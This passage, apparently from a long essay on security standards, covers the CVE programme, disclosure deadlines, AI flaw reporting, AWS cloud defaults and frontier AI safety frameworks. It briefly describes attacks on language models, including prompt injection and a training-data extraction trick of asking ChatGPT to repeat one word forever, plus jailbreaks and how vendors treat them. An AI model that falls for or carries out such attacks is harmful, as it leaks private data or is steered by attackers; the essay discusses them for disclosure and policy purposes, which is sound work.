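In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire and had not been renewed. The contract was worth $57.8 million and was due to end on 16 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended it for 11 months at the last minute. In the meantime, people close to the programme had set up a CVE Foundation to explore other ways of running it, and the security firm VulnCheck had reserved blocks of CVE numbers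 in case the supply stopped. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own identifiers.

Funding is now safer, though the arrangement is still opaque. In January 2026 CVE's board was told that funding would not lapse in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing sources, that CISA had moved the programme to a protected line in its budget. MITRE has repeatedly refused to show the contract to a board member who asked for it. The 24-member board is mostly advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

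CISA argues against private stewardship of the CVE program because companies would face conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other governments to share the costs and control. Shared funding looks like the better protection against another funding scare, as long as the numbering stays in one system. If every region numbered flaws separately, customers would again lack a common way to identify them, as they did before 1999. The European Union's database still depends on CVE numbers, so a failure in Washington would still affect Europe.

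Money is no longer the programme's only difficulty. CVE's contributors had published over 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, driven partly by researchers who use AI to find flaws. CISA published a plan to improve the records in September. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, as saying he supported everything in the plan, along with "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". But he complained that a growing share of records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software, so tools cannot automatically check whether a company is affected. Congress is considering a proposal to formalise the programme, and officials have warned that rigid rules could limit its ability to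 adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

### Deadlines for fixing a flaw

A shared catalogue helps only if people report what they find. In the 1990s, someone who found a flaw could tell the company that made the software and risk being ignored or threatened with a lawsuit. They could instead publish the flaw at once, which pushed the company to act but gave attackers the details before users had a fix.

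In 2000 a security consultant who used the name Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short set of terms that anyone who found a flaw could adopt. The vendor had five working days to answer a report. If it answered and stayed in contact, the finder would help reproduce the flaw and hold off publishing while the vendor worked on it. Otherwise, the finder would publish. The same year CERT, the response centre founded after Robert Morris's 1988 attack, said it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not there was a fix.

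Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to turn this kind of practice into a recognised rule. In February 2002 they submitted a draft to the IETF proposing that vendors acknowledge a report within seven days and aim to fix the flaw within 30. Participants objected that the IETF's business was protocols, not the conduct of companies and researchers, and Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft within weeks. The IETF already had a Best Current Practice label for operating advice, but participants would not extend it to disclosure rules. A group of software makers and security firms, including Microsoft, later wrote its own guidelines.

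Google settled the deadline question in practice. In July 2014 it announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any company's software. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it automatically. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that customers would suffer. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a repair already scheduled. Google also reported that, of the 154 Project Zero flaws fixed so far, vendors had fixed 85 percent within 90 days. That figure excludes flaws still unrepaired, so it slightly overstates the policy's success. Since 2021 the team has generally waited 30 days after a timely fix before releasing technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

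The formal standard, ISO/IEC 29147, appeared in 2014, some 14 years after RFPolicy. It covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, and a companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should handle vulnerabilities internally. In both, the committee recorded the steps that vendors and finders broadly agreed on but left the disputed repair deadline to be settled in practice. Governments have since required some organisations to have disclosure processes, and in July 2026 American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies issued joint guidance on setting them up (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

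Vendors gained a private warning and a predictable period to prepare a fix, but they could no longer postpone it indefinitely. A small vendor gets the same 90 days as Microsoft. Finders gained credit and a way to pressure vendors without looking reckless, and many companies later began to pay them through reward schemes known as bug bounties. In return, finders gave up immediate publication and took on weeks of unpaid correspondence. The deadline did not protect them from lawsuits, so researchers now ask companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. Users had little say in these rules, though they carry the risk between publication and the day they update their software.

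### Lists of AI failures

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on language models in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Nearly 500 people joined the project, proposing 43 threats and cutting them to ten over several rounds of voting. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, ranked first in that list and again in the 2025 edition. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), OWASP released a similar list in December 2025 for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), covering risks such as goal hijacking and tool misuse.

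MITRE's counterpart is ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, grouped by the attacker's aim. It grew out of MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks.

| List | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | Test data for eight places, a survey of practitioners for two |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Expert votes |
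| OWASP Top 10 for AI agents | Expert judgement, with real incidents as illustrations |
| MITRE ATLAS | No ranking. Case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations support the entries |

Voting is a sensible way to start when nobody has data, and the experts were right to take prompt injection seriously. But the vote cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody has tested a large number of AI applications in the same way and counted the failures. Experts who read the same reports may also mistake a memorable attack for a frequent one. *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* describes a more careful way to include a risk without data. The web list's team wanted to warn developers about trusting AI-written code, but had no data showing that such code caused significantly more risk. They added a separate entry outside the ranked ten, and Tanya Janca, a lead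 author, explained openly that the entry rested on experience and community feedback.

Some evidence suggests that security specialists and the public see different failures. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared vendors' policies with academic papers and 320 incidents from a public database. Vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical attacks, while most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. The database relies on cases submitted by journalists, researchers and users, so it over-represents newsworthy failures and doesn't measure how often failures occur.

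### Reporting a flaw in a model

The CVE system works well for the ordinary software around a model. The flaw JFrog found in mcp-remote has a CVE number because it was a bug in a program with numbered versions. A model's behaviour is harder to record. The model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a useful report has to give a rate rather than a single example. The company can change the model without telling users, which makes an old report impossible to reproduce. The same trick may work on several companies' models, and then the finder has to figure out whom to tell.

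Some researchers have applied the disclosure rules for software to AI. In 2023 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, following Project Zero's 90-day deadline although no AI standard required it.

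*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a more organised trial at that year's DEF CON hacker conference, where participants reported flaws in OLMo, an openly available language model. Participants had to support their reports with statistical evidence, and a panel settled disputes. The organisers dealt with one problem by changing the model's documentation to exclude uses such as legal advice. This warned users but did not change the model, and vendors could easily overuse such a low-effort remedy. The paper also notes that there was no culture of reporting such flaws outside the event.

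*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for the people who find them; disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour; and a way to send each report to every developer it affects. The last matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because models share weaknesses and their developers compete.

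In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found them inconsistent. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while MITRE ATLAS's had 53. Only three systems let people report flaws anonymously, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The team judged AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

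Their answer is a single open-source form. Three yes-or-no questions sort the report, only six fields are compulsory, and the finder can send the completed form to several developers, databases and response centres at once. CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face and several developers helped shape it, and some have committed to receiving reports. The team improved the form by watching security researchers use it, but has not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. Its categories of flaw draw on OWASP's AI lists, so the votes of OWASP's volunteers will influence how people classify future reports. If many reports end up under "other", OWASP should consider revising its lists.

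AI vendors' disclosure policies are uneven. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors, using data up to August 2025. Just over a third had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 percent mentioned AI in their policies. Those that did usually accepted reports about familiar security failures, such as one customer reaching another's data. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules, only three treated them as eligible. Google's explanation for excluding them was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason holds for an insult or a rude poem, but not when the user is asking for help with a weapon, because the victims are other people. Some developers invite jailbreak reports separately, and one programme in the study was devoted to universal jailbreaks.

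Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67 percent of the vendor policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. Roughly 54 vendors, or one in five of the whole sample, had one. The protection these clauses promise may be narrower than it sounds, since a researcher testing something outside the stated scope cannot count on it.

An AI company that wants outsiders to find dangerous behaviour should name that behaviour in its scope, say how soon it will reply, and promise not to close the accounts of people who follow the rules. The risk of account closure makes the approach of Google's Project Zero harder to apply to AI. Project Zero could hold Microsoft to a disclosure deadline because it could study Windows on its own machines and had a large company behind it. Someone testing a closed AI model usually needs an account with the developer, who can end the research by cancelling that account.

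## Copying one company's template: cloud computing

In cloud computing, customers rent servers, storage and software that run on someone else's machines, so the seller sees far more of the failures than anyone else. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began renting out storage and servers in 2006. NIST published its final definition of cloud computing in 2011, and ISO and IEC issued a code of practice for cloud security in 2015. In the meantime, customers worked largely from the sellers' guides.

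A cloud provider can learn from many customers' systems, while a company with one online shop learns only from its own outages. AWS attributes its main guide to staff who have "helped design and review thousands of customers' architectures", but it doesn't publish those reviews, so readers can't check whether they support the advice. Sellers also had a more practical reason to write guidance, because a customer who rents a server controls only part of the machine, and each side could easily assume that the other was handling security.

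### Who secures what

AWS settled who is responsible for cloud security with its shared responsibility model, which most other large providers have since copied in some form. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and software that run its services, while the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service, as AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* explains using a rented server (EC2) and a storage service (S3).

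| Task | Rented server (EC2) | Storage service (S3) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting buildings, hardware and network | AWS | AWS |
| Updating the operating system that the customer's service runs on | Customer | AWS |
| Deciding who can read the data | Customer | Customer |
| Choosing encryption options | Customer | Customer |

Suppose a clinic keeps patient scans on an EC2 server and someone finds a flaw in the server's operating system. The clinic has to install the fix, whereas AWS would install it if the scans were in S3. With either service, if a clinic employee makes the scans public, AWS treats that as the clinic's mistake.

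The model also helps with audits. A customer can show its auditor AWS's documents on the data centres, and needs to produce evidence only for its own share. AWS and the customer also have some duties in common, such as training their own employees.

### A review the customer marks itself

AWS published the first version of its Well-Architected Framework, a guide to designing systems on its cloud, in 2015. The framework now has six pillars: operational excellence, security, reliability, performance efficiency, cost optimisation and sustainability. Each pillar has review questions, 57 in total according to Towards the Cloud, a consultant's blog.

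Under each question, AWS lists the practices it recommends. One reliability question is about backups. The team says whether it has identified the data it needs to back up, encrypts the copies, makes them automatically and regularly restores some data to check that the copies work. A team that has never restored a backup can't be sure it works, and people often learn this only when a restore fails.

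A review covers one workload, AWS's term for the code and resources that make up an application. The people responsible for the workload answer the questions, usually in a free online tool that flags high-risk issues. They then write an improvement plan, make the changes and review the workload again later. AWS's *The Review Process* (2020) recommends that the team that built the system review it continually instead of holding a formal meeting.

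AWS describes its Well-Architected review as a conversation and "not an audit mechanism". Engineers are more likely to admit that they have never tested their backups if nobody is grading them. But a finished review proves little to anyone else. A buyer whose supplier advertises one should ask which high-risk issues are still open.

Competitors copied the format. Microsoft published a Well-Architected Framework for its Azure cloud in 2020, with the same five pillars that AWS had at the time. AWS added a sixth pillar, sustainability, the following year, but Towards the Cloud complains that a 2018 checklist without it still appears on the first page of search results.

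### Two templates for running software

Heroku, a company that hosted other companies' web applications, produced one of the most copied sets of operating rules. Its engineers published *The Twelve-Factor App* in 2011, after seeing hundreds of thousands of applications run on their platform. One rule is to keep passwords and other settings out of the program's code. A team meets this rule if it could publish its code at any moment without giving away a password. Another rule is to store nothing important on the server, so that operators can replace servers freely. This is good advice in general, and it also suited Heroku, which regularly restarted its customers' servers and wiped their local files each time.

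Google's engineers wrote *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) for companies that run large services. The book describes the error budget, a way to settle disputes between developers, who want to release new features, and operators, who want to keep the service stable. The two sides agree on a target, such as keeping the service available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Developers can keep releasing features until outages have used up that allowance. After that, they release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

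Some of Google's advice doesn't work for smaller companies. The book puts the minimum for a round-the-clock emergency rota at eight engineers if they all work at one site, which is more than many start-ups employ. A small company can still copy the error budget, which needs only a target and a record of outages. In 2018, Google's engineers published a follow-up workbook with examples from other companies, including the retailer Home Depot.

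### Defaults are the strongest template

Every customer starts with the default settings, including those who never read a guide. Amazon S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and AWS's *Heads-Up* notes that new buckets have always been private. Customers still exposed their data by changing the permissions, which they could do in two separate places. One option that sounded safe, access for "authenticated users", let in anyone with an AWS account, even at another company.

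In October 2017 a large consulting firm left buckets containing access keys open to the public. In February 2018 visitors to a Los Angeles Times site unknowingly ran code that mined cryptocurrency, because strangers could overwrite files in one of its buckets.

In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) found 240,461 S3 buckets by guessing likely names, searching the home pages of a million popular websites for links and looking through internet address records. In June 2018 anyone could list the files in 11.01 percent of these buckets, read files in 8.46 percent and write to 2.29 percent. These figures probably overstate the share for S3 as a whole, because buckets linked from public websites are easier to find and some are meant to be public.

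AWS responded in 2018 with Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would open a bucket to the public. It was on by default for buckets created through AWS's website, but not for those created by scripts, which many companies use. On 5 April 2023 AWS began extending the default to all new buckets, and by 28 April it had done so in all its regions (AWS, 2023). A script that tries to make a new bucket public now gets an error unless it removes the block first, which requires a separate permission. AWS left existing buckets as they were.

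Nobody appears to have measured S3 exposure the same way before and after the change. The closest figures are in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which covers thousands of customers of the company's monitoring and security software.

| Datadog's customers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets open to the public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| S3 buckets covered by a public access block | 73% | 79% |
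| Azure storage containers open to the public | 5% | 2.6% |

The difference between Continella's 11 percent and the 1.5 percent can't be credited to the new default, because the two teams looked at different populations. Both S3 figures also date from after the default changed. The share of blocked buckets rose by six points while the share of public ones hardly moved, which suggests that the newly covered buckets were mostly ones nobody would have made public. The new default prevents future accidents, which a survey of existing buckets can't easily count. Many public buckets are also harmless. The security firm Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten of the public buckets it scanned between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

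Microsoft began blocking public access for new Azure storage accounts in November 2023, and Datadog partly credits this for the fall in Azure exposure. The change didn't affect older accounts, so the exposed share may have fallen because new accounts were added, because owners secured their old ones, or because Datadog's mix of customers changed.

The same survey has better evidence on a different setting, which makes it harder for attackers to steal a rented server's temporary credentials. For years customers had to turn it on themselves. AWS then made it the default for a popular version of its operating system, and later let customers make it the default for a whole region. Among servers launched in the two weeks before Datadog collected its data, 42 percent enforced the protection, compared with 10 percent of those more than a year old. Growing awareness may explain part of the difference.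 However, 70 percent of all servers had recently used only the safer method that the setting requires, and just 32 percent enforced it. That left 38 percent whose owners could have turned on the protection without breaking anything but had not.

Customers keep bad defaults as readily as good ones. When a customer sets up Azure's AI service, Microsoft creates long-lived access keys, which thieves can steal and use to sell access to the models. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that 97 percent of the Azure organisations it studied left these keys enabled. Only 17 percent of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service, used its long-lived keys. The real gap is probably smaller, because Datadog counted available keys for Azure but only keys in use for Bedrock. Microsoft launched its AI service with the riskier option switched on, even though cloud companies had spent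 years learning from S3 that customers keep default settings.

The main limit of a new default is that it leaves older systems unchanged. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports that the spread of public access blocks is levelling off, and advises customers to turn the block on for their whole account so that it covers old buckets too. A seller that changes a default should also tell customers which of their existing systems the change doesn't cover.

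### What people copy

When there is no default, people look for an example. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017, first reported in 2016) tested how much the source of the example matters. They gave 54 people, most of them students, four Android programming tasks, each with at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that also worked. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes per task, and the instructions did not mention security. One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only two books, and another only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A fourth group could use anything.

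| What the group could use | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The official documentation group finished 40 percent of its tasks and the Stack Overflow group 67 percent. Both groups produced the same number of secure solutions, and nearly all of the Stack Overflow group's extra solutions were insecure. The documentation seems to have reduced insecure solutions more than it increased secure ones. The book group did best on both completion and security, yet only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

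Participants in the free-choice group usually started with the official documentation, then pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Some knew they shouldn't, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code anyway. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow discussions that contained working code, ten offered only insecure code, and only three of those ten explained the danger.

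The experiment was small and its tasks did not involve cloud computing, but the same problem appeared outside the laboratory. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) studied how Google ranked Stack Overflow's encryption examples. They estimated at least a 22.8 percent chance that one of the top three results would lead to insecure code, and found that people clicked on the insecure examples more often.

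For cloud systems, the nearest evidence comes from infrastructure scripts, which tell a tool which servers to set up and how. In *The Seven Sins*, Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) read 1,726 scripts by hand and identified seven recurring signs of weak security, such as passwords written into the script. They then built a program that searched 15,232 scripts from 293 public projects and found 21,201 instances of these signs, including 1,326 passwords. Heroku's engineers had published their rule against putting passwords in code eight years earlier. A password or other secret typically stayed in a script for 20 months, and one stayed for 98.

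The researchers reported 1,000 randomly chosen instances to the projects concerned. Developers replied to 212 of the reports and agreed to fix 148, so the totals may include many instances that are not real security flaws. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with two other scripting tools and found 46,600 instances in 50,323 scripts. Neither study traced where the flagged lines came from, so neither shows that copying caused them.

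Many developers now ask an AI model for the script instead of searching for one. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 89 requests designed to elicit insecure scripts, such as a request for an outdated encryption method. Only 7 percent of the scripts were secure. Explicitly asking for secure code raised the figure to 17 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for Gemini. Because both models are now old and the requests were adversarial, the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

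For a fairer comparison, Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, write scripts for 100 tasks, then ran three automatic scanners on the results and on 634 scripts written by people. Shaw compared scripts of similar size because short scripts get more warnings per item than long ones. Every configuration's scripts got between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many warnings per item as the human-written ones. The gap was widest, at 4.9 times, for scripts that set up a single item, and was no longer statistically significant for those that set up twenty or more.

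Over half of Shaw's requests asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port. Models still did worse than people when Shaw left those requests out. But only 15 of the 100 requests didn't mention security, too few to establish what models do when left to choose. The human scripts also came from public collections, some meant as reference examples, so the people who wrote them may have been more careful than most.

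A script that works isn't necessarily safe, as Acar's participants found. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) reports the same for AI-written scripts in Terraform, a widely used tool. A script's validity, security and ability to run were partly independent, so passing one check didn't reliably predict passing the others. This makes the seller's defaults more valuable. Amazon's block stops a careless script from making a bucket public whether a person or a model wrote it, although a model told to make a bucket public can also add the line that removes the block.

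### How to read a seller's template

The main advantage of a seller's template is that it rests on real systems and can change quickly. AWS changed the default for new S3 buckets worldwide in about three weeks, less time than ISO members take to vote on whether to start a standard. AWS took longer to decide on the change. It introduced its block on public access more than four years before applying it to all new buckets, and was already recommending it during that time.

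One drawback is lock-in, where a customer who follows the advice finds it hard to leave the provider. Readers can test for this by crossing out the product names in each step. "Restore a backup regularly" makes sense with any provider. If a step no longer makes sense, readers can check whether a competitor sells an equivalent and how much they would have to rewrite to use it. Lock-in can be worth accepting, since a customer who moves from a rented server to a managed service also hands over the job of updating the software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a list of precautions that isn't tied to one seller.

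Sellers also have an interest in what their templates recommend. AWS ends its explanation of shared responsibility by pointing readers to its partner companies and software marketplace, and it has hundreds of partners who help customers with reviews. That doesn't make the advice wrong. AWS's cost pillar, for instance, teaches customers to spend less on AWS, and advice that reduces the seller's revenue is a good sign for readers to look for. Readers can also look for missing subjects that a neutral author might have included. For example, none of the six pillars is about how easily a customer could leave AWS.

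The hardest fault to spot is blame that the seller has shifted to its customers, because the division of duties looks so reasonable. Under AWS's model, the S3 exposures were the fault of the customers, who had opened the buckets. UpGuard, a security company that reported finding thousands of such exposures over four years, argued that S3's design was at fault. UpGuard sells protection against leaks, but its argument is persuasive. When thousands of customers make the same mistake, the seller can prevent more of it with one change than the customers can by being careful. AWS eventually made that change without changing the official division of duties. Google's cloud business now uses the term "shared fate" to mean that the provider should help customers set up their systems safely as well as tell them which parts are their job.

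A reader can look for this fault by asking, for each duty on the customer's side of the list, how often competent customers fail at it and whether the seller could make that failure impossible or difficult. If the seller could but has only published advice, the template is protecting the seller. AI developers' safety frameworks need a slightly different check, because the developers write them mainly for themselves and are tempted to set duties that are easy to meet.

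## Company safety frameworks: the template for frontier AI

AWS wrote its guidance after reviewing thousands of customers' systems. Anthropic had much less experience to draw on when it published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Language models were then little more than chat programs, and nobody had used one to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) explained in a review of the policy that it wanted rules for risks that did not exist yet but could appear quickly.

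The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one. Anthropic promised that if a model gained a certain dangerous ability, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

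### How the template spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR compared three policies that August. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The new policies came from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and four smaller developers (Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere). METR counted how many of the twelve included each of nine elements.

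| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

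Every company promised some oversight and some way of revising its policy, which are easy commitments to make. Fewer promised measures that could delay a product. Thorough testing was the least common, although without it a company may never find out that its model has crossed a threshold. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as a detailed procedure. Cohere's policy also fits the comparison poorly, because it deals mainly with matters such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

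Companies had several reasons to copy the format. Sixteen of them pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy. Another reason, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies usually took more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. This is plausible, because a few laboratories compete for the same researchers, but Amodei is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's influence.

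### How a framework works

The companies use different names for much the same steps.

1. The company names a danger and works out how a model could contribute to it. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
2. It sets a threshold, an ability that would make the danger serious unless the company added protection.
3. It tests its models for that ability, typically during training and before release.
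4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some make misuse harder, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions.
5. Senior staff decide whether to release the model. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.
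6. The company publishes its findings and reasoning.

OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with Astra, which was then unreleased. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after a few days of tests, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

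OpenAI added these safeguards without having shown that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has done the same for biological weapons risks. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

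At both companies, the working rule is to act when testers cannot rule a danger out. Anthropic wrote a version of this rule into its policy in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to show that a model was well short of each threshold. The rule is probably the most useful practice from these frameworks, because tests of dangerous abilities rarely give a clear yes or no.

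### One threshold, two wordings

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower biological threshold, for models that help people with little expertise, and a higher one for models that help create new weapons. The table compares the lower thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | People with a basic technical background in a relevant field |
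| What they could do with it | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with possibly catastrophic damage | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 |
| What the company must do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, access controls and rewards for finding jailbreaks | Reduce the risk sufficiently before release and secure the model during development |

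If a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a small amount of a known poison but can't help with spreading it, it has probably reached OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's threshold requires help with both making and using a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, so Anthropic could reasonably decide that the model has not reached it.

The baseline a company compares its models with matters more each year. OpenAI compares its models with tools from before ChatGPT, so it cannot excuse a new model by pointing out that rivals' models already give the same help. Google DeepMind also uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic states no baseline for its lower threshold, which leaves more room for argument. Meta sets its thresholds by what its model would "uniquely enable", so an ability that other companies' models already offer may not count.

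The companies differ more at the higher threshold. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could make a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 using the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred leading experts. OpenAI asks whether the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological agent from start to finish without human help. If either is true, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during the model's development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

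Anthropic says the stronger safeguards would have to defeat even well-funded attackers and would probably include security good enough to stop most governments from stealing the model. But it lists these among its recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. It promises to give its own models protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and to offer policy advice to governments.

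The different wordings have not yet led the companies to behave very differently. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The next month, OpenAI said its models were approaching its own lower threshold for biology and described the protections it was adding. Both companies had similar models and similar evidence. The wording will matter more when the evidence is less clear or the safeguards cost more.

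### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The 2023 version had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was Medium or lower. The new version has only High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The change was smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it contrasted the new rules with the earlier refusal to release anything above Medium, because the old limit also took safeguards into account. But OpenAI no longer sets a maximum level for the remaining risk and asks only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, which is why *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

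OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that it would instead handle the risk through rules for its models and products and through investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for regulators that explains how its practices fit new laws and includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers (OpenAI, 2026). The framework that OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach still leaves the subject out.

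Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews, which had covered only public launches, to large internal uses of models that could dangerously speed up AI research. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower tier of "tracked" abilities to catch less extreme risks sooner, a year after OpenAI removed its own lower levels.

Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and publishes a log explaining the changes. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak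 than a theft. That may be right, but the change came in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic removed that wording. It divided its safeguards into those it would carry out regardless of what others did and a more demanding set for the whole industry. It also promised two new publications. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why the company thinks it is right to continue. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company must report on but is not bound to meet.

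By July, Anthropic had made four smaller revisions. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also narrowed the group guaranteed to see an unredacted report from all regular staff to at least 200 people, because some of the contents were too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

The clearest source on the other nine companies is METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. xAI relied heavily on numerical test scores. Microsoft sorted abilities into low, medium, high and critical, the same four levels OpenAI had used until it cut them to two in April. Companies that borrow a template do not automatically adopt its later revisions, and readers of old AWS checklists had a similar problem.

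### Promises that depend on rivals

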